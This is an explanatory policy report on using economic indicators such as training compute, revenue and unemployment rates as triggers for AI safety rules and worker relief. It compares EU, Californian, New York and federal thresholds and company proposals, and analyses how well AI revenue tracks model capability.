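# Economic indicators of AI capability as triggers for policy

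## What must an indicator do before a policy can depend on it?

Some rules for artificial intelligence (AI) take effect only when a measured quantity passes a set value. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, puts extra duties on "large frontier developers". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a collection of AI laws, a company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million "in the preceding calendar year". It must then publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. If a developer that meets the training threshold first passes the revenue threshold during 2027, these duties begin in January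 2028, regardless of what its models can do before then.

Revenue is an indicator here, a quantity that can be measured repeatedly and stands in for something harder to observe. The $500 million is the threshold, and the rule that links the two to a set of duties is the trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, uses "threshold" for the whole rule. Separating the value from the rule is useful because a legislature can choose a sensible indicator and still set the value too high or too low.

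SB 53 uses revenue only as a proxy for a developer's resources. The act directs a state agency to keep the definition aimed at "well-resourced" developers, and it uses the count of operations to identify the most advanced models. Other policies need an indicator of capability, meaning what an AI system can do at a given cost and reliability, whether or not anyone yet uses it that way. A model that can find flaws in banking software for a few dollars apiece has that capability on the day its training ends, even if no customer ever uses it. Policymakers care most about consequential capability, which is capability great enough to cause large economic change or serious harm if people used it. Nobody can measure this directly, so a policy has to rely on signs of it, which appear at very different times.

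### From a trained model to the national statistics

AI capability reaches official statistics in six steps, each of which takes time and can fail. A developer trains a model and releases it, people and firms adopt it, some of them pay for it, firms build it into their work, and the results appear in figures for output and jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and the researchers checked and revised, divides the same route into three stages: the capability exists, organisations deploy it, and society begins to change. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by the president's economists in the White House's 2026 economic report, describes the commercial part of the route, in which investment buys better performance at lower unit cost, which leads to more usage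 and then to revenue for AI firms.

The earliest available indicator is the computing power (compute) used for training, which companies can estimate in advance because they plan large training runs carefully. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) explains that compute measures risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with a model's loss (its error at predicting data), loss with capability, and capability with risk, and all three correlations are imperfect. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Evaluators can test the model itself once training ends, but as Sarma and colleagues point out, a test can establish performance on a narrow task much more easily than the broad, real-world abilities that cause the most concern.

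A developer may hold a model back for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons while its own staff use it every day. The capability exists, but none of the indicators that come after release in the chain detect it.

Adoption can be very quick, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but it can also be hard to measure. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, it may not know how many people run the model. *The California Report* therefore suggests collecting figures from the companies that host models. Revenue is an even weaker indicator, because free use and downloaded models may bring the developer none, and a price cut can shrink revenue while use grows.

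The longest delay usually comes when firms build a technology into their work, because they have to reorganise around it. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take that long, since cloud services can distribute software almost at once and a sufficiently capable system might help deploy itself. But the reasons for delay remain. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, list slow implementation, missing complements (the skills, data and procedures that a tool needs) and imperfect measurement. They also cite evidence that AI tools can slow down experienced software developers on some complex tasks, so adoption may at first reduce productivity.

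Economists usually look for the effects of a new technology in total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. The White House economists write that this measure "is not a leading indicator" of AI's impact on the American economy. Businesses must first adopt a technology and then adapt to it, and many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. They cite Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. They look for earlier signs in research spending on AI and the output of AI firms. Both come earlier, but research spending reflects what companies expect their models to do, and those expectations can be wrong.

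Other official figures can mislead in the opposite direction. By the same economists' calculation, AI-related investment raised gross domestic product at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, before any productivity gain from that investment. An observer watching only GDP could have mistaken the effect of this spending for evidence of greater AI capability. AI's effect on employment could go either way. Employment rises if AI makes workers more productive, the savings reach customers as lower prices, and demand then grows faster than the labour needed per unit falls.

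There is therefore a trade-off, because each link in the chain adds influences other than capability: prices, law, management, consumer demand and the business cycle. An indicator near the start is affected by few of these and arrives early, but it doesn't show whether the capability will have any effect. An indicator near the end measures the effect that people feel, but it arrives late and also reflects everything else that moves an economy.

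Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, wrote in its June research note (2026) that decision-makers should not rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators. Yet the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) deliberately uses direct measures of economic impact in place of "more leading, speculative indicators", and on July 1, 2026 it showed no decisive evidence of an economic transformation. That result is equally consistent with AI that can do little of consequence and with highly capable AI that firms have not yet reorganised to use.

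### Safety triggers and relief triggers

How late an indicator can be and still be useful depends on the policy's purpose. A safety trigger switches on duties or limits for AI developers, such as testing, reporting or a block on release. A relief trigger switches on help for people or regions hurt by economic change, such as longer unemployment benefits.

A safety trigger has to fire before release or misuse, and for some duties before training. Sarma and colleagues give the plainest case: a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern when it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. There is a practical side too. A regulator can hardly expect a developer to have handled its training data in a prescribed way if the developer learns only after deployment that the rule covered it. Wage and productivity figures are no use for this purpose, and last year's revenue is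 useful only if revenue tends to come before danger. (A 2026 proposal from Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, would also count research spending, which could bring in a developer that has sold very little.)

Relief can wait until the harm appears, but its trigger must attribute the harm to AI or at least measure its size. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* would expand support when "AI-driven disruption" exceeds defined thresholds, which would require estimating how much of the disruption AI caused. Anthropic's economic framework, as Fortune (2026) reported, sorts its responses by the national unemployment rate, which requires only a measure of size. That may well be enough for general income support, since people who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession also need income. Attribution matters more when the remedy is specific to AI, for instance when a government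 must decide whether to retrain people out of an occupation or wait for its employers to start hiring again.

A government can wait for harm to appear before it triggers relief, but it has to build the relief programme well before then. Retraining capacity, portable benefits and the budget for larger unemployment payments all need years of legislative and administrative work. A government that reacts only to observed effects is also assuming that the disruption will unfold over years. Sarma and colleagues warn that rapid automation of a broad range of office work could outpace retraining and ordinary job changes.

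### Six tests for an indicator

Economists who design warning systems for banking crises have already faced many of the same problems. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that such indicators should ideally be judged by how well they serve the policymaker's decision, which means considering timing and stability as well as accuracy. *Training Compute Thresholds* and *The California Report* offer similar checklists for AI. Together, these works suggest six questions to ask about any proposed indicator.

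1. Does it follow capability? The indicator should rise when capability rises, and by an amount that people can interpret. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) ranks two common candidates on a related scale: capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute is further removed from risk again. Some quantities fail on direction alone. The Stanford lab left the ratio of capital to output out of its tracker because automation might push it up at one stage and down at another.

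2. How much lead time does it give? Lead time runs from the publication of the signal to the event for which the policy is meant to prepare. If a statistical office publishes a quarterly figure two months after the quarter ends, a change on the quarter's first day stays out of sight for five months.

3. How noisy is it, and how much do later revisions change it? A figure that jumps about will cross a threshold by chance. One that statisticians revise may turn out never to have crossed it, after the policy has already started.

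4. Can anyone separate AI from other causes? Unemployment rises in recessions. Company-wide measures have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since a conglomerate's revenue or headcount does not distinguish its AI work from the rest of the business.

5. How easily can an interested party manipulate it? A developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and stay out of a rule's reach with hardly any loss of real capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* counts this in favour of compute, because a developer who cuts compute and keeps the same algorithms ends up with a weaker model. Sarma and colleagues are less reassured and warn that thresholds on inputs can encourage gaming as well. The disagreement turns on how freely developers can change the algorithms.

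6. Who can obtain the data? When a company alone decides whether a rule covers it, it can simply decide that the rule does not. *The California Report* cites an earlier New York law on AI under which "widespread null compliance" followed from that arrangement. Cloud providers, by contrast, can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. SB 53 tells the state agency that reviews its definitions to prefer ones that outsiders can verify.

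### False alarms and misses

However well an indicator does on these tests, a trigger built on it will sometimes be wrong. It may fire when the condition it is meant to detect is absent (a false alarm) or fail to fire when the condition is present (a miss). *The California Report* gives an example of each for rules based on company size. Such a rule could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with highly influential models, and cover a huge firm from another industry that is only trying AI out.

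When a condition is rare, even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that fifty companies develop AI and that five of them have a model with some dangerous capability. A revenue rule flags four of those five, along with nine of the forty-five harmless companies. *Toward robust early-warning models* (2015), another study of banking crises, expresses the two kinds of error as rates. The miss rate is the share of real cases that the rule fails to flag, here one in five. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here nine in forty-five, which is also one in five. Even with both rates at that level, nine of the thirteen flagged companies are harmless.

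Whether the rule is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does harm *m* and a false alarm does harm *f*, the total harm from errors is *m* + 9*f* under the rule, 5*m* if nobody is flagged, and 45*f* if everybody is. The rule therefore beats both alternatives only if a miss is between 2.25 and 36 times as harmful as a false alarm. Below that range the government does better with no trigger, and above it the duty should apply to every developer.

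The harm from a false alarm, *f*, depends on what the trigger does. If it only obliges a company to file a report, *f* is small, and a low threshold on a crude indicator is defensible. If it blocks a product's release, *f* is large, and the same indicator at the same threshold may do more harm than good. *Training Compute Thresholds* reaches the same view on different grounds. It argues that cruder proxies should trigger cheaper and less definitive requirements, and that stricter requirements call for better proxies and, other things equal, higher thresholds. American environmental regulators already work this way. They first check whether the concentration of a contaminant has passed a set level, and only then carry out a full assessment of the ecological risk.

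## What thresholds exist or have been proposed?

The best-known AI thresholds with legal force are safety triggers. The European Union's and California's already apply, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. The relief triggers are still proposals from companies, a senator and a congressional candidate, and several have no numerical threshold.

### The EU: training compute, or 10,000 business users

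The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) that carry "systemic risk". The main criterion for systemic risk is "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Since nobody can measure that directly, Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities when its cumulative training computation "measured in floating point operations is greater than 10^25". The act lets the European Commission amend this threshold because the most advanced models keep changing.

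A developer that reaches the threshold, or learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and under the act's original timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

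The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the 10^25 compute threshold. Annex XIII of the act lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. Only the criterion on reach comes with a number. The act presumes a high impact on the EU's market once a developer has made the model available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". A separate EU law on online platforms counts ordinary users and sets its threshold at 45 million. The number of business users is a rough guide to how far a fault could spread through the economy, since a firm that registered and never came back counts as much as one that runs its customer service on the model. A model that reaches 10,000 isn't automatically designated, because the Commission still weighs reach against the other criteria.

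### American laws and bills: compute plus revenue

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a higher compute threshold, 10^26 operations, and add a revenue test of $500 million a year. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, points out that both laws use revenue only to define a "large frontier developer". A company that passes only the compute threshold is still a "frontier developer", with lighter duties. In California, it must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue.

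The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. The state replaced this test with California's revenue threshold when Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill. The two states' laws still differ in some ways, such as incident reporting. New York requires reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on the incident's severity, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS.

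The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would have kept the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers, according to a news report on ArcaMax, and would also have excluded every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats its author's earlier objection that a rich laboratory with no sales could train frontier models "while owing nothing".

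Six members of the House then introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes duties that rise with a developer's size. By the LessWrong post's summary, the July text had three levels:

- Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish transparency reports and report incidents.
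- A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months, would also register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.
- A "very large" developer, at $5 billion and $10 billion, would in addition keep a licensed outside body on hand for continuous assessment. About five companies would qualify.

Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed it as one of three serious federal proposals, along with the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none is law.

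Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 combines the European compute figure with a wider financial test. A "Covered Developer" builds models "requiring more than 10^25 training FLOP" (floating-point operations) and either earns more than $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue", adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Counting only AI revenue should exclude very large firms that are just experimenting with AI. Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, hire an independent evaluator and report critical incidents within 15 days. Anthropic also proposes that a government agency review the criteria every year. It expects dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense.

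These differences matter most for an unusual company, such as a laboratory that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing. For the same, equally dangerous model, the laboratory would have the lighter duties in California and New York and under the July FRONTIER Act, no duties under the June draft, and the full set under Anthropic's proposal. The EU would presume systemic risk as soon as the laboratory put the model on the European market.

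### What the revenue figure stands for

In all these rules, revenue thresholds mostly select companies that can afford the duties. If an outside audit costs $5 million, it would take 1 percent of revenue from a company at the $500 million threshold and 10 percent from one with revenue of $50 million. This explains why the FRONTIER Act reserved continuous outside assessment for the very largest developers. Anthropic explicitly separates the two roles in its framework, where a model's capabilities are the reason for covering it and the financial thresholds are there "to capture very large developers".

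The June federal draft used revenue to determine which developers had to assess their models for catastrophic risk, but not to judge whether a model posed such a risk. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Each large developer would have published the thresholds it used to make that judgment.

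Revenue is somewhat related to harm, since more people can misuse a model that has more paying customers. But a company's model doesn't change when its sales rise from $499 million to $501 million. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of ability to pay, because a laboratory with billions from investors can pay for an audit before it has any customers. That is a good reason to count research spending as well, as Anthropic does.

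### The June 2026 executive order: a classified test of capability

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets its threshold on capability itself. The order, dated June 2, gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The agencies were also to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order gives no numerical threshold, and any that the agencies have since chosen may be secret.

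Formally, designation has very few consequences. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The White House presented the resulting framework to leading AI companies on August 4 and did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that neither state-of-the-art capabilities nor national security risks had a clear definition. Models with downloadable weights appear to fall outside the framework,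 although they include the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. If so, a model could pass any capability threshold the NSA might set and still not be designated because its weights are downloadable.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed which models it covers among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI...*. He calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, so he evidently doubts that it is voluntary in practice. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

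The order's trigger comes closer than the other safety triggers here to measuring consequential capability, at least for cyberattacks. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the tests. But it means that a small developer can't predict whether the rule will apply to it, and nobody outside government can check whether officials apply the same threshold to every company.

### Relief at 5.5 or 10 percent unemployment

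The most detailed relief trigger is in the Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. Its three tiers correspond to unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and a rate "exceeding historical peaks". The company chose unemployment because it is "widely understood, regularly measured, and directly captures labor market health".

The measures in the lowest tier are meant to start now, so it is hardly a trigger. They include investment accounts for every American, wage insurance (a temporary top-up for people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one) and tax credits for firms that adopt AI but keep their workers and move them into new roles. The accounts need years to grow, so Anthropic wants the government to open them before any disruption is visible.

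At around 10 percent, the government would automatically extend unemployment insurance on the same terms in every state, and people who had used up their benefits would receive monthly payments. Anthropic criticises the triggers in the existing federal programme as late and uneven. At this level the company would also support rules and incentives that make firms displace workers more slowly, provided that they apply to the whole field, since a firm that slows down alone loses its market to the others. The same threshold could therefore lead to limits on how companies deploy AI as well as relief for workers.

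The top tier has no figure. It applies when unemployment rises above "historical peaks", which in the United States could mean the 14.8 percent of April 2020, the highest in the monthly series that begins in 1948, or the roughly 25 percent that economists estimate for 1933. Anthropic is also less sure which policies should follow at this tier. It names a universal basic income, taxes on AI use and public funds that hold stakes in AI as candidates for research, but says it is not ready to advocate any of them.

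Anthropic itself points out two weaknesses of the unemployment rate. People may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse, so it wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income as well, though it sets no thresholds for these. The rate also doesn't show whether a shock is temporary or a lasting fall in demand for human work, so someone would still have to decide which kind of response to make. Some remedies that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one by tying income more closely to employment.

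Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February that Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, planned a bill that would trigger "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Federal grant and loan programmes, regulators and policymakers would then have to prioritise the effects of their decisions on employment. A second planned bill, which has no reported trigger, would tax AI companies' revenue to pay for retraining.

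The reported rule does not distinguish unemployment caused by AI from unemployment with other causes. American unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent from the middle of 2008 until early 2015, so a financial crisis would have set off the trigger and kept it on for years. The rate has reached 10 percent in only three episodes since the Second World War, in the early 1980s, in 2009 and in 2020. The lower threshold is still defensible, because a false alarm that led agencies to pay more attention to jobs during an ordinary recession would do little harm. The two-quarter wait is harder to justify for such a mild response, since it delays the signal by at least six months.

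### Proposals that leave the number open

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, announced an "AI Dividend" in April 2026 while running for the US House. Payments to Americans would begin "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to a policy memo quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The plan would also fund training and government oversight of AI.

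In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores names three conditions that could start the programme: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, and rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching growth in jobs. He wants the programme to respond to "real-world conditions, not political discretion", but none of the conditions has a number, so whoever later decides what counts as "sustained" or "rapid" will exercise that discretion. The third condition also requires an estimate of how much productivity growth AI has caused.

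One of his funding sources contains a more precise threshold than the triggers do. The government would receive warrants in leading AI companies, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price well above today's. The warrants become valuable only if the shares rise past that price, so no official has to declare that the threshold has been met. However, a share price reflects investors' hopes as well as any effect AI has had on workers.

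OpenAI's proposal to expand cash support, training and wage insurance when disruption "exceeds defined thresholds" is vaguer still. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the company had received more than 400 responses by June 9. *Policy Analysis*, a critique on an anonymous website, objects that OpenAI names nobody to define the measures of displacement or set the thresholds, which anyone can check against OpenAI's own summary. The omission matters because the institution that sets the thresholds could make the programme generous or useless.

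The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticises OpenAI for directing some of the help at "industry-specific displacement". The institute compares this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme whose strict eligibility rules, it says, kept benefits from workers. Limiting help to industry-specific displacement avoids paying for ordinary recessions, but someone must then determine why each worker's job disappeared. Schatz's and Anthropic's national rates avoid that problem because they don't depend on the cause.

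### The Windfall Clause: profit as a sign of capability

Financial thresholds can serve purposes other than gauging a company's means. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed the Windfall Clause, a commitment by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause measures profit as a share of world output. In the proposal's illustrative schedule, a company owes little until its annual profits pass about 1 percent of that output, or more than a trillion dollars today.

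The proposal describes a windfall as profits that no firm could earn without "fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI capabilities". Profit is therefore an indicator of capability here, as it was in a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined artificial general intelligence by the profits it could generate. The threshold is so high that false alarms should be rare. It would often miss transformative AI, however, because competition could pass most of the gains to customers and leave the company that built it with modest profits. Such misses are tolerable when the aim is to share wealth, since a company without a windfall has none to share, but the clause would be triggered far too late to warn of danger. It also binds only companies that choose to sign it.

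### The thresholds side by side

| Rule | Indicator | Threshold | Action | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | More than 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Law; duties began August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | At least 10,000 | Presumption of wide reach, which the Commission weighs in designating a model | Law |
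| California SB 53 | Compute and gross revenue | More than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million a year | Published safety framework, summaries of internal risks | Law, in force |
| New York RAISE Act | Compute and revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million a year | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Compute, revenue and AI spending | 10^26 operations; higher tiers from $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in spending | Reports for all; audits for larger developers | Bill, since revised |
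| Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework | Compute, and AI revenue or research spending | More than 10^25 operations, and over $500 million or over $1 billion a year | Risk reports, independent evaluation | Company proposal |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber capability | Not public | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days | In effect; framework unpublished in October |
| Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework | Unemployment rate | About 5%, about 10%, above historical peaks | Preparation, then wider benefits, then lasting income support | Company proposal |
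| Schatz's jobs bill | Unemployment rate | Above 5.5% for two quarters | Federal bodies give priority to employment | Reported as planned in February |
| Bores's AI Dividend | Participation, wages, productivity without job growth | No numbers | Payments, training, AI oversight | Campaign proposal |
| OpenAI's adaptive safety nets | AI-driven disruption | No numbers | Cash, training, wage insurance | Company proposal, "exploratory" |
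| Windfall Clause | Profit as a share of world output | Large payments above about 1% | Company gives away part of its profits | Voluntary proposal from 2020 |

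## Does AI companies' revenue follow capability?

The main argument for using revenue as an indicator is that it is much harder to inflate than a benchmark score. A developer can raise a score by training its model on questions like the ones in the test, which may not make the model more useful, but thousands of companies are unlikely to pay more every month for a model that doesn't help them. Revenue also covers every kind of work that customers pay for, including kinds that nobody has written a test for, and new figures appear several times a year.

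An AI company's revenue can only follow the capability of the models it sells, and it also depends on prices, the number of customers and the company's accounting methods.

### Growth since 2024

The best public series comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic. A run rate is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year. The combined rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Anthropic won some of its business from OpenAI, but such transfers don't affect the combined rate.

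The biggest jumps in revenue came after clear improvements in what customers could buy. OpenAI made about $28 million in 2022, when its GPT-3 model was a niche product, and reached a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, after it launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. You and Bye suggest the 2026 surge may have a similar cause. Coding agents, which are programs that write and run code with little supervision, became good enough for much more work around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in three months.

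Revenue can also grow through diffusion, as more people adopt existing models and current customers find more uses for them. Adoption of a new product usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as fewer potential customers remain. You and Bye expect revenue would keep growing for a while if progress stopped tomorrow. If the two companies' combined revenue passed $300 billion in the next year and progress then stopped, they think AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry anyway.

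For You and Bye, the answer depends on whether each new level of capability starts its own S-curve in revenue. If it does, revenue can only keep growing this fast while models keep improving, so a slowdown in revenue growth would be evidence that progress had slowed. If there is one curve for the whole technology, growth will slow when the market fills up, however good the models become. Data since 2024 can't distinguish between these possibilities, because capability and adoption both grew rapidly throughout. Revenue growth may already have slowed a little within 2026. The companies' combined revenue rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took about four months to double again. You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take that comparison literally.

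### Converting revenue into capability

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to put numbers on the link. It wants to predict when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the three methods in its August 2026 model fits the leading company's run rate as an exponential function of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points of ECI. If revenue rises from *R*₀ to *R*, the fit therefore implies

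points gained = 15 × log₁₀(*R* / *R*₀).

The forecasters put the current pace of progress at 15 points a year, so each point is worth about 24 days.

Because revenue rises steeply with ECI, large errors in revenue turn into fairly small errors in ECI. Suppose revenue doubles only because more firms adopt existing models. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.30, so the formula gives a gain of 4.5 points, or 3.6 months of progress, even though the models haven't improved.

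The historical fit already includes the usual amount of diffusion, though, so errors come mainly from changes in the pace of diffusion. If adoption alone had been doubling revenue every year and then stopped, tenfold annual growth would fall to fivefold, and 15 points of real progress would look like 10.5. The forecasters expect a slowdown of roughly this size. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but their median estimate of current growth is five- to sevenfold. The fit also can't hold indefinitely. If it did hold, another 48 points, or a little over three years of progress, would raise Anthropic's revenue from July's $65 billion run rate to the output of the entire world.

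They trust revenue less than uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a company's own programmers, partly because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift would correspond to Automated Coder (one of them uses 20-fold). Revenue also depends on how a company divides its computing power between customers and research, and on its profit margin from serving customers. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not grow exponentially with ECI. A regulator would find it even harder to match revenue to a capability, since nobody knows what revenue to expect from a company whose model can help someone make a pathogen.

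### What counts as revenue

A run rate is an informal measure. A company can calculate one from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to explain its method (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products.

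When a company is growing quickly, estimates of its annual revenue depend heavily on the period used. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at $6.7 billion. That is about $27 billion a year, but the run rate for July was $40 billion. Companies also choose which months to announce. Heninger (2025) expected that choice to be biased, so he used full-year revenue in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. In its estimates for 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI allowed for an error of about 30 percent either way in each reported figure.

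Sales through cloud providers also make revenue harder to compare between developers. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. A developer that uses gross accounting records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, while one that uses net accounting records $80 of revenue and the same profit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) reported that Anthropic uses the gross method and OpenAI uses the net method for some partner sales. The correct method depends on whether the developer is the principal in the sale, meaning roughly that it controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product, and two companies with the same business can reasonably reach different conclusions about this.

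This difference led to a large correction in autumn 2026. In late September, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained that the figure on OpenAI's usual basis was $50 billion. Someone had "grossed up" the higher figure so that investors could compare it with Anthropic's. Both figures were defensible, but only the lower one was comparable with the $40 billion that OpenAI had reported in August. Comparing the higher figure with August's would have suggested growth of 75 percent in about two months, when the real growth was about 25 percent.

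A regulator couldn't fix this by applying the same correction to every company. The $20 billion gap implies that partners kept about 29 percent of OpenAI's gross sales. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that switching to net accounting would lower its reported revenue by only 6 to 10 percent.

The formula from the AI Futures Project's fit shows how much each of these errors would matter:

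| Error | Revenue too high by a factor of | False gain in ECI points | Equivalent months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using Anthropic's gross revenue in a net series | 1.06 to 1.11 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| A reported figure 30 percent too high | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Using OpenAI's $70 billion instead of $50 billion | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Using OpenAI's July run rate for its second quarter | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
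| A doubling from diffusion alone | 2 | 4.5 | 3.6 |

These errors would not spoil a comparison over several years, but they matter much more for a safety trigger. Developers release new models every few months, so a two-month delay could mean that a duty starts after a release instead of before it. A company's accounting could also determine whether it falls above or below a legal revenue threshold when its revenue is close to it.

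### OpenAI's flat autumn

At the end of November, OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below the company's expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini cites. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists as one of the two models at the top of ECI.

At 15 points a year, two months of progress is 2.5 points. Under the historical fit, that should have raised revenue by 47 percent, to about $73 billion. Even at five- to sevenfold annual growth, revenue would have risen by 31 to 38 percent in two months. An observer looking only at revenue would have concluded that progress at OpenAI had stopped.

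Competition could explain much of the gap. Customers choose between models, so a company's revenue depends on how its model compares with its rivals' as well as on what it can do. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. Google's new Neon model was also taking market share, although it came out only in late November. The AI Futures Project fitted its curve to the leading company's revenue, and by August that company was Anthropic. Checking whether Anthropic gained the revenue that OpenAI failed to gain would test this explanation, but the accounts in Anthropic's stock-market filing stop at September 30.

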